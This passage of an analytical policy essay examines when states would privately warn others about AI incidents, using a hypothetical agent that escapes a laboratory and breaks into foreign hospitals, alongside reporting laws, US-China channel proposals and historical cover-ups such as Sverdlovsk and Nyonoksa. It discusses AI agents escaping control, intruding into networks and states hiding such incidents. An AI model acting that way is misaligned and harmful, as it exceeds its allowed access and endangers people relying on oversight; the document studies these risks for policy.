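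A state that chooses what to share with an agency in confidence also gains influence over what the agency does. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a short review of Carnegie and Carson's book, notes that the United States shares the most intelligence with the IAEA and can steer its scrutiny. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but warns that it creates risks for the organisations that do the verifying as well as for the spies. If Orland's rivals saw an incident agency as a mouthpiece for Orland, they would stop reporting to it.

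### When a closer look reveals too much

A private report would still leave Tessia wondering whether the agent is really off. The surest way to find out would be to send engineers into the laboratory, where they would see much else. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state can secretly try to build new weapons and the other tries to catch it. An agreement deters cheating only if

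δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having an agreement, and G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons. The cost of an attempt is k, and δ (below 1) is the weight both states put on the next round. The left side is the most a cheat can lose by being caught, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.2, S is 1 and G is 5, monitoring must expose at least one attempt in five.

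If monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always agree on enough of it. But if inspectors also learn too much that would help their own state in a war, that state does better to break the agreement and attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would expose cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could tell the difference. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the inspections had worked. But Britain refused such inspections at home, and it worried about what France would learn as well as what its enemies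 would. It had promised to defend France under the Treaty of Locarno, but its stocks of war material had run low, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. A warning can therefore also reveal to the warned party something the sender wants to hide from it.

In Iraq, the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not check the programmes without learning about his protection. A neutral monitor can in principle solve this problem by reporting only whether a state is keeping the agreement, and the United Nations inspectors were supposed to be neutral. This solution fails if either side thinks its enemy can read the monitor's files, and Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

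The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s while limiting what inspections revealed. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. The second round of talks produced a narrower plan to closely monitor a single production site. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

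Their account explains when an agreement is possible better than when one is reached. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy suits the part of Orland's warning that Orland can separate from the rest. An agency can pass on the name of the flaw and the dates to search without knowing where the laboratory is, and Tessia can confirm the flaw on its own machines. Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies to the claims that only a visit could confirm, such as that the agent is off or that it entered just two networks. Even for these claims, Orland may be able to offer something like the missile sensor. For example, it could let the agency watch traffic leaving the laboratory's network but not what happens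 inside. That might show that the agent was no longer sending commands from the laboratory, but it would not rule out a copy running elsewhere.

### Private channels for AI incidents

The most detailed plan for private warnings about AI, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), covers dangerous abilities as well as accidents. It borrows its approach from software security, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. A finder, such as an AI company or an outside researcher, would report a dangerous ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the serious reports to the agencies and companies that can prepare for the threat, to give them as much time as possible before the ability becomes public knowledge. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a company discovers before release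 that its model is good at breaking into computers, and the government and AI developers use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure.

O'Brien and colleagues recognized that finders had several reasons not to report, and they wanted Congress to clarify the law and impose stronger duties. They also warned that if definitions are vague, companies may flood the coordinator with reports to avoid blame, or keep quiet about anything that might fall outside the legal protections.

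In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed a legal duty to report incidents. The plan was meant to improve on the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system is safe to release, and then tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakened the argument. This definition of an incident is clever because it includes near misses. However, the proposal covers only systems that the public can already use, so it would miss internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

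O'Brien and colleagues had named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one of the organisations that might lead work on a common language for reports. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists six members in the scheme: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

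- weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to get around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

In this scheme the warned parties are also the rivals. The agreement is meant to lower the exposure cost by restricting what recipients may do with the information. They can use it for purposes such as improving safeguards, monitoring or safety tests, but not to build a better product. In Jansen's terms, that lowers κ, the share of an advantage that a competitor can copy. But a company can hardly tell whether a competitor's engineers are using what they read in their ordinary work, so the restriction probably works best for weaknesses that all six companies share, since each gains when the others' models are harder to abuse.

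The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no figures and has an interest in the scheme looking successful. Its members also did not include Hugging Face, which needed the warning most in July 2026, though the forum says it wants to bring in other AI companies and explore sharing with governments.

The brief's most contentious advice is that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less. That reasoning is sound, since having to report to a regulator makes every disclosure more burdensome. But the advice also suits companies that want fewer duties, and it means governments would not receive the warnings unless the law separately requires a report. The brief does accept formal reporting of serious incidents if the definitions are narrow and the deadlines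 don't assume that a company has already found the cause.

Laws that require a report usually promise some confidentiality. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or a competitor cannot get them through a records request. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cyber-security and national security. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

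In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and security interests in the information they receive. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. This is the closest either law comes to a private channel between Orland and Tessia. Neither law guarantees that a foreign hospital will be warned. Each additional authority that may read a report also makes a leak slightly more likely.

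Confidentiality can help only if a company knows it has something to report and reports it promptly. In August 2026, OpenAI learned of an intrusion into an Australian government portal that had happened in June, and it told the Australian government in September. No public evidence shows that it waited for fear of what a rival might learn. It may have been checking the facts or taking legal advice, or its staff may have been busy with the Hugging Face investigation. A government is also awkward to warn privately, because it may be a customer and a regulator as well as a victim. Better secrecy could at most have shortened the delay after OpenAI learned of the intrusion.

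## When the country to be warned is also the rival

Suppose the agent had broken into hospitals in Varn instead of Tessia. The doctors who need the warning would then work for the same government as the analysts who want to know what Orland's agent can do. Orland can choose how much to tell Varn, but it can't tell the doctors without telling the analysts. A private warning to Varn always reaches the rival, so l, the chance of a leak, is 1.

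If Orland still gains 10s by warning Varn and loses 6 when Varn exploits the report, it hides accidents with s between 0.3 and 0.6, the same range as when it has to publish.

Privacy doesn't make Orland's claims more credible either. In Farrell and Gibbons's subversion case, Tessia could believe a private admission because it didn't lead to a probe. But Varn would respond to the same admission by disconnecting its hospitals and probing the laboratory. Even in private, Orland therefore does worse by admitting a grave accident than by calling it minor, so Varn can't rely on a reassurance.

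A confidential report to Varn still keeps the details from everyone else. If criminals who read about the flaw would do Orland another 2 of harm, its loss from publishing would be 8, and it would hide accidents up to 0.8. If it told only Varn, it would hide accidents up to 0.6.

### When the receiver holds back

Orland loses the 6 only if Varn acts on what it reads, and Varn may decide not to, because Orland might then stop warning it. Let G be what Varn gains by exploiting a report, and W the value to Varn of the warnings it would stop receiving. Varn exploits the report if

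G > W

Some warnings benefit Orland even when Varn exploits them, and Orland would hardly stop sending those, so Varn stands to lose only the warnings between 0.3 and 0.6. At q = 0.1, about three of these come up in 100 months. If protection is worth as much to Varn as it was to Tessia, each is worth 22.5 on average, and W grows by about 0.68 for every month that Varn expects the arrangement to last. A successful probe gains Varn 5 and costs it 1, so G is 4, which equals the value of about six months of warnings. If Varn expects the arrangement to last longer than that, it holds back and Orland reports everything.

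But if a report would let Varn steal an AI model worth 40, the arrangement would have to last almost five years to be worth as much. Varn might therefore exploit only the report that matters most.

Orland would also have to notice. If someone breaks into the laboratory a month after a report, Orland may not be able to tell whether Varn did it or, if so, whether Varn learned about the update server from the report.

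Varn can leave the laboratory alone, but it can't forget what the agent did. Its restraint therefore helps Orland about as much as repairing the laboratory before reporting would, since either one prevents the attack but not the copying.

### Why a rival may be worth warning

Orland had a reason to protect Tessia because the two countries share a power grid. Its reasons to protect Varn, a rival, are less obvious, but danger in Varn can also reach Orland. The agent's programs may spread from Varn's hospitals to Orland's. Varn may also find the programs on its own, mistake them for an attack and strike back.

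Suppose that the risk of spread makes a warning worth 4 to Orland per unit of severity, and that Orland would lose 80 from retaliation. A warning prevents retaliation. Without one, the chance of retaliation rises in proportion to severity. If that chance is 10 per cent after the worst possible accident, a warning is worth another 8 per unit of severity, or 12 in all.

| Chance that Varn retaliates for the worst accident if nobody warns it | Orland's gain from warning, per unit of severity | Hidden range | Protection Varn loses |
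|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.3 to 1 | 91% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.3 to 0.75 | 47% |
| 10% | 12 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 16% |
| 20% | 20 | None | 0% |

A state that fears mistaken retaliation may therefore be franker with a rival than with a friend.

This works only if Varn believes that the break-in was an accident. A state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident once Varn caught it. But it would not name the flaw and list the infected machines while its programs were still running, because Varn would use the list to remove them. Orland's most convincing warning is therefore prompt and detailed, so it also reveals the most. If a rival sends hospitals a coarse notice that tells them to go offline tonight and gives no reason, they may suspect that the notice is itself the attack.

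### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody.

Pakistan's military spokesman spoke publicly before India did. On 10 March, he said that the air force had detected a fast-moving object inside India at 6.43 p.m. The object had turned towards Pakistan and crashed about seven minutes later, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had flown at about 40,000 feet and at up to three times the speed of sound. Pakistan traced it to the area of Sirsa in northern India, collected the wreckage and concluded that it was an unarmed missile.

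On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing. It expressed regret and announced a high-level inquiry. It did not name the type of missile or the launch site, or explain why it had not warned Pakistan.

On 12 March, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. It wanted to know the missile's type and specifications, why it had changed course, and whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why that had failed. It also asked whether India routinely kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, and why India had not admitted the accident until Pakistan announced it.

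Fear of revealing military information does not easily explain India's silence on the first evening. Pakistan's radar was already tracking the missile's speed, height and path, so a call saying "one missile, unarmed, fired by accident" would have revealed little more. The benefit would have been large, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed amiss, and that India had not used the hotline between the two armies. The people in charge may not have known what had happened, or may have been unwilling to admit it without permission from above, and seven minutes was very little time to find out or get permission. A 2005 agreement requires both countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it did not cover an accident with a cruise missile.

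Exposure fits India's later omissions better. Answering Pakistan's questions would have shown how quickly India could launch and whether it could stop a missile in flight, and a joint investigation would have shown more. India kept the inquiry to itself. In August 2022, its air force identified the missile as a BrahMos, announced the dismissal of three officers and blamed them for departing from standard procedures, whereas in March India had cited a "technical malfunction". Embarrassment would also explain the omissions. Pakistan's press conference exposed information too, by showing India how early Pakistani radar had detected the missile.

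### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory into a Chinese network, or the reverse, would leave both governments with the same problem. Plans for a channel grew out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of that summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Both governments published texts after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them.

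| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

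Apart from "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, the two texts nearly match, but the governments disagree about what should come of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that Beijing was ready to keep talking to Washington about AI but wanted the United Nations at the centre of a global system (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

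It is unclear whether the channel works yet. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a Chinese state television feature, quotes Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If the governments fear misunderstanding, the benefit of warning each other can outweigh the harm from exposure.

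Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing but, when asked what they would be, said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

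The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November as part of the trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments also had not published what a notice would contain. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the channel would prompt any warning that a government would not have sent anyway.

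Like accidents, the threshold for reporting them may stay secret because disclosing it could inform a rival. Under an American executive order of June 2026, security agencies test AI models' skill at cyberattacks to decide which ones need special review. Asia Society notes that the test would be classified, because publishing it could reveal what the agencies know about attack and defence. If Washington and Beijing agreed to report any incident involving an ability above a certain level, each would learn something from the level the other proposed.

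### Proposals for the channel

The most specific proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. After the Beijing summit, Karson and Koh provisionally recommended a voluntary channel between civilian agencies in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Officials would use the channel routinely, and it would carry technical facts but no accusations. Each of these ideas would affect Orland's choice differently.

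A voluntary channel wouldn't change which accidents Orland hides unless it also made warnings faster or exposure less harmful, because Orland would use it only for accidents it wanted to report anyway. A duty to report would be hard to enforce, since Varn often couldn't tell that Orland had hidden something. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to accept such a duty. But coarse notices stop working without rules, so one compromise would be to keep reporting voluntary and require every notice to follow a fixed form.

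A related difficulty is that Karson and Koh's definition of an incident covers only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. These are Orland's most severe accidents, which it reports even without an agreement.

Limiting the channel to technical facts without attribution would keep it from filling up with accusations, but would do little to reduce the harm from exposure, which comes from the technical facts themselves. If officials applied the rule too strictly, it could also exclude the fact Varn most needs to know, that the agent belongs to Orland and escaped by accident. Karson and Koh would send incidents elsewhere if they are clearly adversarial and have been attributed to a state, but an agent's break-in may look adversarial until its owner explains it. The rule would have to forbid blaming the other side while allowing a government to admit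 its own part.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre host the channel for the United States, and that the foreign ministry and the internet regulator host it for China. They expect civilian bodies to keep talking through political shocks that would lead armies to break off contact. But civilian hosts would probably not do much to keep the information from security agencies. In China, the ministry that collects reports of software flaws shares them with the Ministry of State Security. In the United States, Asia Society expects the National Security Agency to insist on a major role in assessing advanced models.

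Good hosts make warnings faster, and speed affects what Orland reports more than reliability does. If half of Orland's calls went unanswered, its gain from warning and its exposure cost would both halve, so it would still hide the accidents from 0.3 to 0.6. If Varn read every warning, but too late to get more than half of the benefit, Orland would gain only 5s and still lose 6. Orland would hide everything from 0.3 up, unless it had used the delay to repair the laboratory. One existing line, the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

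Of the proposals, the model most clearly supports routine use. If Orland regularly sends Varn small, useful warnings that it would otherwise keep to itself, Varn has more to lose by exploiting a serious one, so W rises. Regular messages also mean that a notice no longer proves that something grave has happened. However, Varn can count the messages and work out how accident-prone Orland is.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later proposal by Godek and Elmgren, models a standing dialogue on the talks that the two countries' navies and air forces hold about dangerous encounters at sea. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, share information regularly, set up procedures for notices and review past incidents. Reviewing an incident afterwards suits a sender that needs time for repairs before it explains the cause. The plan also includes industry representatives,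 who could help with the technical detail but would bring competing American and Chinese AI companies closer to the reports.

Karson and Koh want the channel to concentrate on shared risks such as misuse by criminals, malfunctions and theft by third parties. Both governments gain from stopping these, but warning a rival about theft is risky. If the United States told China that criminals had stolen an advanced American model, Chinese intelligence would also learn that a copy existed outside the laboratory, possibly with weaker protection. China might then try to obtain the copy instead of helping to contain it.

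### Missing facts and unanswered calls

A government can only warn a rival about what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in neither country currently supply the information a notice would need. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator or meeting any deadline. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. In China, the government has wide powers over companies but splits oversight among several bodies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand to see a company's internal records.

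After OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian portal, for example, even a perfect hotline between governments could not have carried a warning until the company discovered it. Karson and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway, since that will take time and the channel might be needed before the reporting systems are ready. That seems right, as long as neither side takes silence on the channel as proof that nothing has happened.

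The record of earlier hotlines is poor. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the Defense Telephone Link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

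In both 1999 and 2001, the harm had already happened, so Beijing could show its anger by refusing to talk, with little risk to its own safety. If an AI agent were still spreading through Chinese hospitals, refusing a call would also mean turning down a way to stop it. That gives a government more reason to answer, but only if it knows that the call is about a danger it can still reduce. Political leaders would be more likely than technical staff who exchange messages every week to see such a call as a move in a dispute.

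The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials staffed it, rather than bodies with technical skill and authority over AI. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack, because the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

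A notice can also reveal that the sender is ahead, or that its laboratory has a flaw. In the race model, the effect of revealing a lead depends on its size, which neither side can measure well. The effect of revealing a flaw is easier to judge, because the recipient can exploit it until the sender repairs it. Neither government has suggested that the channel would suspend their rivalry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

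Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. These would provide little warning, but they would establish regular exchanges that the receiver would not want to lose.

### Criteria for alerting other countries

The criteria that LaRoche finds missing exist at least as a proposal. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, set out eight checks, roughly in this order:

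1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer's loss of control? If so, countries should alert one another at once, before anybody has confirmed harm.
4. Is it a single event or part of a pattern?
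5. How severe is the harm, on a scale with five levels?
6. If the harm is not severe enough by itself, do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Could irreversible harm have consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If nothing went wrong in the end, did the near miss reveal a risk that other developers or countries also face?

Orland's accident meets the third criterion at noon on Wednesday, when the staff learn that the agent has escaped. A rule that required confirmed harm would make Orland wait, because its laboratory staff can't see what is happening inside a foreign hospital. Gomez and Machado compare their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's law, and warn that rules requiring confirmed harm will miss such cases until it is too late. They also warn against rules that cover only single events and thresholds that depend on legal judgements nobody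 can make in an emergency.

The criteria measure how much other countries need a warning, but not how much giving one would harm the sender. The incidents that call for an immediate alert are also among the most revealing. The theft of a model shows that a laboratory's security has failed, and an agent's escape shows what the agent can do. In one respect, the sender has even less reason to disclose a near miss, since there may be little harm left to prevent. Orland would hide a revealing near miss for the same reason it would hide the break-in at the library printer.

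Reporting harmless near misses could still make serious reports easier to send. Orland could send near-miss notices in place of some of the needless notices it would otherwise send as cover, without making any hospital go offline for nothing. The near-miss notices would have to use the same form as notices about real accidents, and most would have to reveal nothing useful to the rival.

Excluding military use leaves out some of the incidents most likely to cause a clash. 陈 recounts a CNN report from September that the US military had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer's further check of the intelligence stopped the operation. Godek and Elmgren propose handling military uses of AI in the physical world through existing defence channels. The two militaries have been meeting regularly, but on 3 December,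 days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress on their memorandum on preventing accidents.

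## What governments did after accidents that exposed military secrets

No AI incident has yet publicly shown what Washington or Beijing would tell the other, so the nearest evidence comes from weapons accidents, such as India's stray missile in 2022. The worked model predicts that a state will report trivial accidents and the worst ones, and hide those in between. Testing this requires judging how bad an accident was, what a rival could have learned from a warning, and why the government acted as it did. Motive is the hardest to judge because officials seldom record that they kept quiet for fear of a rival, and they may give that reason when they were only embarrassed.

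### An anthrax leak blamed on meat

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. People who inhale the spores may feel well for days or weeks, but those who die usually do so within a few days of falling ill.

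The people in danger were Soviet citizens who lived or worked downwind. With a truthful warning, they would have known to take antibiotics, but the United States would also have learned that a Soviet military site was handling anthrax. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but according to Infection Control Today, a trade magazine, it secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades.

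Soviet officials blamed the epidemic on infected meat. They warned the public about it on posters and in newspapers, and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints south of the city. When reports of the epidemic reached the Western press in early 1980, American officials blamed an accident at a military plant. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Soviet and then Russian officials continued to blame meat or other natural causes for ten years.

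In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak without the hospital records, which local doctors said the KGB had confiscated. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families.

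Meselson and colleagues mapped where the patients had spent their days in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five of them lived and worked elsewhere, but had come to an army base in the strip for reserve classes that started on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but rarely did so again that month. Sheep and cattle died in six villages further along the line, up to 50 kilometres away. They estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

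The first patient fell ill on 4 April, so a warning on the day of the release could have reached everyone before they had symptoms. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 27 of the people who died fell ill after that date, according to the published case list.

Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, fire brigades washed buildings, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. These measures alerted residents to a danger, but the authorities falsely blamed it on meat. The false explanation did harm, because checkpoints searched for meat while people who had inhaled spores at work got no antibiotics unless someone at home was already ill. The authorities could have offered antibiotics to everyone in the strip without saying why. But the health officials may not have known the truth, since the military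 took little or no part in the medical response.

There is strong evidence that the state hid the cause deliberately. The KGB took the records, and in 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Why the state hid it is less certain, because the evidence is circumstantial. Carnegie and Carson would separate the fear of being caught breaking a treaty from the fear that a rival will exploit a secret, but here the two overlap, because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and proof of Soviet cheating might have led it to resume developing them.

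The secrecy also partly worked. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths, and Meselson and others who heard them found it plausible but thought it lacked sufficient evidence. The doctors' death count was close to the 66 that Meselson later documented, although other accounts range from about 105 to as many as a thousand. Meselson and colleagues could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what had caused the release.

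### The Kursk and the foreign rescuers

The Russian nuclear submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000, after a practice torpedo exploded and set off others. All 118 people aboard died, but 23 of them survived in the rear compartment for several hours, or possibly days. Britain and Norway had rescue equipment that might have helped them, but both countries belong to NATO, and their crews would have had to work beside a submarine built to attack NATO ships.

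Meduza's *We couldn't tell the relatives* (2020) reports that President Vladimir Putin learned of the sinking on 13 August and the public learned of it the next day. Ilya Klebanov, the deputy prime minister who led the inquiry, said the authorities already knew on 14 August that the crew had died. On 20 August, Putin said that sailors were doing everything they could to rescue their comrades. The authorities did not admit the deaths until 22 August.

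Russia accepted British and Norwegian help on 16 August, after its own rescue craft had repeatedly failed to attach to the hatch. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded. If the 23 men died within hours, even an immediate request for help would have come too late, because the Russian navy took more than 16 hours to find the wreck.

Withholding the news from the public for two days probably hid little from NATO. Norwegian earthquake monitors had recorded the explosions, and The Intercept (2019) describes how an officer of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, followed the disaster from Oslo. The secrets that mattered to a rival were about the submarine itself, which foreign divers would see up close.

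The best evidence on motive is the American transcript of a conversation between Putin and President Bill Clinton on 6 September 2000. Putin said that sending a small submarine down straight away might have raised his ratings, that "we couldn't tell the relatives" about the hole in the Kursk's hull, and that the government had tried to "apply the brakes to all this furor". These are worries about grief and public opinion. He didn't mention guarding the Kursk from Americans, but he would hardly have told an American president that, so the omission proves little.

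Other evidence suggests that embarrassment was a motive. The commander of the Norwegian operation complained that the Russians had given his team wrong information about the currents and the state of the hatch. That information did nothing to protect the submarine's design, but it matched the reasons the navy had given for its own failed attempts. When foreign companies raised the wreck in 2001, they first cut off the bow, which held the torpedo room, and left it on the seabed for the Russian navy to deal with. This could have been done to protect secrets, but unexploded torpedoes were also a danger to the salvage crews.

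Some Russian officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine. The Moscow Times' *On This Day 25 Years Ago* (2025) cites a declassified CIA report from December 2000, according to which the official Russian commission did not blame the United States or Britain, though much of the Russian public still believed in a collision with a NATO vessel. Delay and half-truths had allowed a story to spread that could have turned the accident into a quarrel between nuclear powers.

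### Radiation at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, a village in northern Russia, killed five nuclear specialists. Radiation in Severodvinsk, a city 47 kilometres away, rose to between 4 and 16 times its normal level and fell back within two and a half hours. Residents rushed to buy iodine.

Russia's account changed several times:

| Date in 2019 | What Russian officials said |
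|---|---|
| 8 August | A liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded, with no harmful release |
| 10 August | The dead had been working on an "isotope power source" for such an engine |
| 13–14 August | Villagers should leave for a few hours; then the evacuation was off |
| 26 August | The accident was linked to weapons that Russia was developing because the United States had left a missile treaty |
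| 21 November | The dead had been testing an "unparalleled" weapon (Putin) |
| 22 November | The results of the investigation would stay secret |

On 12 August, President Donald Trump linked the explosion to Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which Putin had announced the year before. In October, an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering one of these missiles from the White Sea, where it had lain since a failed test. Some Western specialists disagreed, including Michael Kofman of the Wilson Center, who thought the Russians were probably testing something else.

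The strongest public evidence of a reactor came from Russia's own weather service, which published a list of radioactive substances in the air over Severodvinsk. The list included barium-139, which has a half-life of 83 minutes, whereas an ordinary isotope power source runs on material that decays over years. Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, concluded that a reactor had been involved. The weather service had published information that another Russian agency was hiding, and its figures could help both doctors and foreign weapons analysts.

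In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations stopped sending radiation data to the international organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. The stations were too far away to be much use to Severodvinsk, but their readings could have helped foreign agencies identify the source. Fear of informing a rival explains the missing data better than anything else in the case. Norway detected traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border, but it detects iodine six to eight times a year and could not link these traces to the accident.

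Three of the injured arrived at the regional hospital in Arkhangelsk that afternoon, and nobody warned the staff that they were contaminated. Doctors treated them without protective clothing, and one doctor later tested positive for caesium-137. Officials had the staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Privately warning the staff to wear protective clothing would have revealed almost nothing to a foreign government beyond what it could learn from Severodvinsk's radiation readings.

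### Chernobyl, where no weapon was involved

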